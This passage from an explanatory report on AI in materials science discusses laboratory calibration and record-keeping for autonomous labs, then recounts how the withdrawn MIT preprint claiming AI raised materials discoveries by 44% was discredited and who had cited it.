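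Withholding all of one laboratory's results is a much better test. A straight line fitted to North's results alone predicts 40, 42 and 44 for South's three catalysts. Each prediction is 12 units too high, so something other than the additive differs between the two laboratories.

Recording the laboratory's name would solve the problem in this example, because a model with a separate baseline for each laboratory would recover both the true effect of the additive and the gap of 12 units. This works because each laboratory tested several catalysts. If North had tested only the 3% catalyst and South only the 4% one, nobody could work out from the results how much of the difference came from the additive.

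Shared reference samples are the more dependable solution. If South also tested the 3% catalyst, it would measure 26 where North had measured 38, revealing the gap. One sample may not be enough, though, because the gap might vary between catalysts. If weak stirring instead kept South's output from exceeding 30, a good catalyst and an excellent one would look identical there, and no later correction could separate them.

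Reference molecules need not add much work. If five sites each made the same ten molecules, they would add 40 syntheses to a campaign of a thousand, or 4%. Hao's slides use the best molecule from Chihaya Adachi's group in Fukuoka as a benchmark for the laser search. A molecule like that could also be used to compare the sites if each site made and measured it.

### What the 2026 roadmap asks laboratories to record

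In July 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee published *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, in which Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues set out a two-year plan for connecting autonomous laboratories. They argue that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one, citing A-Lab's correction and MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide as examples.

Their main proposal on reproducibility is that laboratories document the whole run, not just the result. The records they ask for fall roughly into four groups.

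| Subject | What a laboratory should record |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The plan, each use of a tool, any human approvals, and how the run was evaluated |
| AI models | The model and its version, its settings, the prompts and sources it used, its uncertainty estimates, and the computers it ran on |
| Measurements | The conditions and context, noted when the measurement is made; also what data the software discarded, and why |
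| Costs | Energy per validated experiment, computing per cycle, delays, and the effort spent on verification |

An agent built on a language model may choose different experiments when it starts again from the same data, so it makes sense to record the run. A second campaign that ends with a different material doesn't necessarily contradict the first. With records of both, researchers could see where the campaigns diverged and whether a different choice or a different measurement caused the difference.

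Repeating a result may also be impossible if the model has changed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to treat models like instruments, with known versions and planned retirements, instead of letting a supplier replace one during a campaign. Most agents depend on a few commercial models, which is partly why the roadmap favours models that researchers can download and keep.

These records would make it much easier for another team to check an agent's reasoning, but they would do less to explain a disagreement like the one over rhodium. Even a perfect log of prompts and decisions would not show how the mixture was stirred unless somebody recorded that too, and the four laboratories evidently learned how much stirring mattered only after comparing results. The roadmap calls for measuring how much results vary from run to run, but a laboratory's results can vary very little and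 still be wrong by the same amount each time.

Another recommendation from Ferreira da Silva and colleagues would help more with this. They want someone to check an agent's view of the situation against independent measurements it doesn't control before the agent takes an action with serious consequences. They also point out that a simulation is a poor substitute for an experiment in the physical sciences.

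The roadmap recommends that evaluators consider how well a system recovers from failure, and it calls for a record of discarded data, but it does not explicitly call for laboratories to publish failed runs. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, a scheme for comparing such systems, addresses failure more directly. It calls for the error rate of each step, the variation within and between runs, and a list of the ways the system failed and whether it recovered. It also calls for enough detail about data and protocols for other laboratories to repeat the work.

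It is unclear how much of this will happen. The roadmap's commitments are voluntary, and it sets targets for verification and for a reproducibility benchmark in its first year. It lists six of the 14 milestones in the previous year's version as partly achieved and seven as still open. The other was rewritten.

Publishing failures would be most useful if laboratories also gave the reason for each one. Suppose a recipe normally gives a powder that is 60% target material, but the crucible breaks. If the software records this as 0%, an agent will avoid a good recipe and others like it. If the laboratory deletes every zero to prevent this, the agent also loses the records of recipes that don't work, and another laboratory that trains an agent on the data may spend weeks trying them again.

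## The withdrawn study of AI in a corporate materials laboratory

The cases so far come from computer searches and robot laboratories, mostly run by the people who built them. A more basic question for a materials company is whether scientists who get an AI tool produce more materials that end up in products. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to answer this in a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that such a tool had raised discoveries by 44%. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research. None of the preprint's figures count as evidence, whether they favour AI or not, but this section describes them because many influential people and institutions relied on them.

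### What the preprint claimed

The preprint described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company. It covered 1,018 scientists, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Dugan and Lahart, 2025). The scientists would enter the properties they wanted in a compound, and the tool would suggest recipes, a little like MatterGen generating crystals. The company had supposedly given the tool to teams at different times, in random order.

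Giving teams the tool at different times, in random order, would have been a good design with real data. Suppose the first teams to get a tool go from 10 new materials a quarter to 15, while the teams still waiting go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is four materials a quarter rather than five, because output also rose by one without the tool. When the waiting teams get the tool, their output should jump too. The random order matters because a company might otherwise start with its best teams. This design can also show how a tool changes the work of a whole laboratory, which replay tests can't.

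*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (Shindel, 2025) gives the preprint's headline results as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes. To explain these gains, the preprint divided a scientist's work into thinking of candidates, judging which ones to pursue, and running experiments. The AI had supposedly taken over 57% of the idea generation, leaving scientists to spend more of their time judging its suggestions. The largest gains reportedly went to the scientists with the best judgment, who were already the most successful.

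The preprint provides no support for this explanation, though it is easy to believe. If ten of a tool's 100 suggestions are good and each scientist has time to test 20, one who picks at random will find two on average, while a good judge might find six. Any argument that people are still needed to judge AI's suggestions needs other evidence, such as the work that people still do in robot laboratories.

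The reported results also didn't fit the views of either of the two prominent MIT economists who encouraged the project. David Autor thinks AI could narrow income gaps by letting more people do expert work, but the study reported that the strongest experts gained most. It also reported that AI made the scientists much more productive, an effect on workers that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubts AI will have. Later versions added a survey in which the scientists were broadly unhappy with the tool. The mix of good and bad news probably made the study more convincing, because it didn't read like an advertisement for AI.

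### Warning signs

Shindel, who has a background in materials science, published a list of warning signs on the day of MIT's statement. He admits that they are easier to see in hindsight, and some are stronger than others.

The company was hard to identify. Few American companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and it would be unusual for one to spread them fairly evenly across fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. Shindel could think of four possibilities (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), but none fitted well. It was also strange that a company would run a large randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student instead of publishing them itself.

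The measurements were even less plausible. The preprint's quality score measured how far a material's properties were from target values. Shindel objects that many important qualities, such as durability and ease of manufacture, don't reduce to one number, and that some properties need a logarithmic scale. For example, if the target for electrical conductivity is 1,000 units and two materials reach 100 and 10, they miss by 900 and 990 on an ordinary scale. Their scores are then almost the same, although the first material conducts ten times as well.

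The preprint claimed to have measured novelty by comparing the positions of atoms in the new materials with those in known ones. This is difficult even for specialists working on a single class of material, and Shindel doubts that one score could mean the same thing for an alloy as for a polymer. The distribution of scores also closely resembled a graph in a paper on drug development that the preprint cited. Robert Palgrave, one of the first critics of A-Lab, had been sceptical when the preprint came out, mainly because novelty in materials is so hard to define. Chemists argued for two years over whether A-Lab's 41 claimed compounds were new, whereas the preprint's appendix gave a clear answer for the output of a thousand scientists.

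Shindel also found the results too tidy, because nearly every measure improved and nearly every improvement was statistically significant. A study with an 80% chance of detecting each of ten real effects would detect all ten only about 11% of the time if the tests were independent. Measures of the same scientists' work wouldn't be independent, so tidiness alone is fairly weak evidence of fraud. But even a round of dismissals at the company fitted the theory, with scientists in the bottom quarter for judgement having nearly a 10% chance of losing or changing their jobs, compared with less than 2% for everyone else.

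The result for prototypes deserved more suspicion than it got. The preprint reported the 17% rise with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. Prototypes are rare, though, and counts of rare things vary a lot. If a group of teams without the tool makes n prototypes and an equal group with it makes 1.17n, the difference is 0.17n and its typical random error is about √(2.17n). For an even chance of reaching that p-value,

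0.17n / √(2.17n) ≈ 3.3,

which gives an n of a little over 800. The two groups together would have needed nearly 1,800 prototypes, or about 1.7 for every scientist in the study. A more elaborate analysis might change the number somewhat, and a very productive laboratory could perhaps get there in a few years. It is still a lot of prototypes for a company that nobody could identify.

Even experts didn't always notice such problems. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a computational materials physicist describes taking the preprint's findings at face value.

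### How the study fell apart

On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, e-mailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the preprint's integrity. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and thought the tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also couldn't see why a company with such valuable software wouldn't boast about it. Four attempts at synthesis with MatterGen yielded one disordered product, which supports his doubt that such a good tool existed by then.

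On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) about a web domain that combined the company's name with the word "research". WIPO found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain, and Corning won control of it. Its owner could have sent e-mails that seemed to come from Corning, though it isn't publicly known whether Toner-Rodgers did.

Autor and Acemoglu took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Autor and Acemoglu added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. The author had left MIT by then.

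The preprint was on arXiv, a public repository. As MIT understood the rules, only an author can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he had not. MIT therefore asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted it. No journal had published the study, although people often call it "retracted". According to Shindel, Toner-Rodgers's website said the *Quarterly Journal* had invited him to revise and resubmit it, so it might have passed peer review.

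MIT has not said what its investigation found, citing student privacy law. Shindel calls the work "entirely fraudulent", and Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. But in May 2025 he told other students that he had used real company data, and that after the company wanted to pull out, he had faked the agreement allowing him to use it.

This is hard to believe. Corning and 3M both told Dugan and Lahart that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Other companies might fit the description, but the domain name points to Corning.

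Earlier drafts are also inconsistent. The April 2024 draft reported 421 teams of scientists, but by September the reported number was 221. If the number of scientists stayed the same, the average team size rose from 2.4 to 4.6 between drafts. The AI's reported share of idea generation fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Honest researchers do correct their data between drafts, but the number of teams is a basic fact about an experiment that introduces a tool team by team. Even if his account were true, the figures would be unusable because nobody else could check them.

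### Who relied on it

| Who | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A witness before Congress | November 2024 | Cited the preprint in testimony |
| Nature and The Atlantic | After the preprint's release | Covered the findings |
| The Wall Street Journal | December 2024 | Profiled Toner-Rodgers; published its investigation in November 2025 |
| Congressional Research Service | March 2025 | Cited the preprint in a briefing; updated the briefing in May |
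| European Central Bank | April 2025 | Referred to the preprint |
| The Economist | Before MIT's statement | Cited it; published an article about the affair in May 2025 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) originally summarised three studies. The version updated on 16 May, the day of MIT's statement, has only two, and the missing one is presumably Toner-Rodgers's. For the European Central Bank, Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a speech by the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, *The transformative power of AI* (2025). Lagarde began by observing that it is often hard to tell fact from fiction early in a technological breakthrough.

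Both the briefing and the speech came after Autor and Acemoglu had gone to the disciplinary committee. Toner-Rodgers also presented the work at a Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March. Elkan's e-mail and MIT's public statement were 19 weeks apart. There are good reasons to keep an accusation against a student private until a committee has examined it, but in this case it meant that officials went on using a study that its early supporters already doubted.

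There doesn't seem to be any count of later papers and reports that repeat the figures, so it isn't clear how widely they still circulate. An independent archive still hosts the uncorrected March version of the congressional briefing, under the same title as the corrected one. The figures could also appear in works that cite the testimony or the press coverage without mentioning the preprint. A claim that AI helped company scientists discover 44% more materials almost certainly comes from this study.

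### Evidence from real companies

No sound field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced the withdrawn one. A replacement would measure researchers' output, or the time from idea to product, at a working materials company, and compare researchers who had an AI tool with similar researchers who didn't. Field studies of AI in other jobs are a poor substitute because experiments have concentrated on fairly simple tasks, and for complex work the evidence is mixed on whether stronger or weaker workers gain more.

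The absence of such a study doesn't show that the tools fail to help. A discredited study isn't evidence for or against an effect, and companies may have internal results that they don't share. But the results they publish are likely to be the flattering ones. If a company would boast about a successful tool, as Elkan argues, outsiders would hear much less about an unsuccessful one. Lila Sciences, for example, has announced new catalysts without the measurements others would need to judge them.

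Time to product is especially hard to study because products take so long to develop. The organic laser project led from Toronto, for example, was still working towards a commercial material after six years. It also had no comparison group and wasn't a trial inside a company.

A company could run the experiment that the preprint described. It would need to introduce a tool to its teams in random order, decide beforehand what counts as a new material, and let outsiders inspect the raw records. Prototypes alone would be a weak measure for most companies. A simple two-group comparison would need nearly 600 prototypes from teams without the tool and about 700 from teams with it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 17% at the 5% significance level. Several companies could pool their results, or a single company could measure earlier steps that happen more often, such as how many candidates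 pass a standard laboratory test. Faster progress through those steps would still have to show up later in products.
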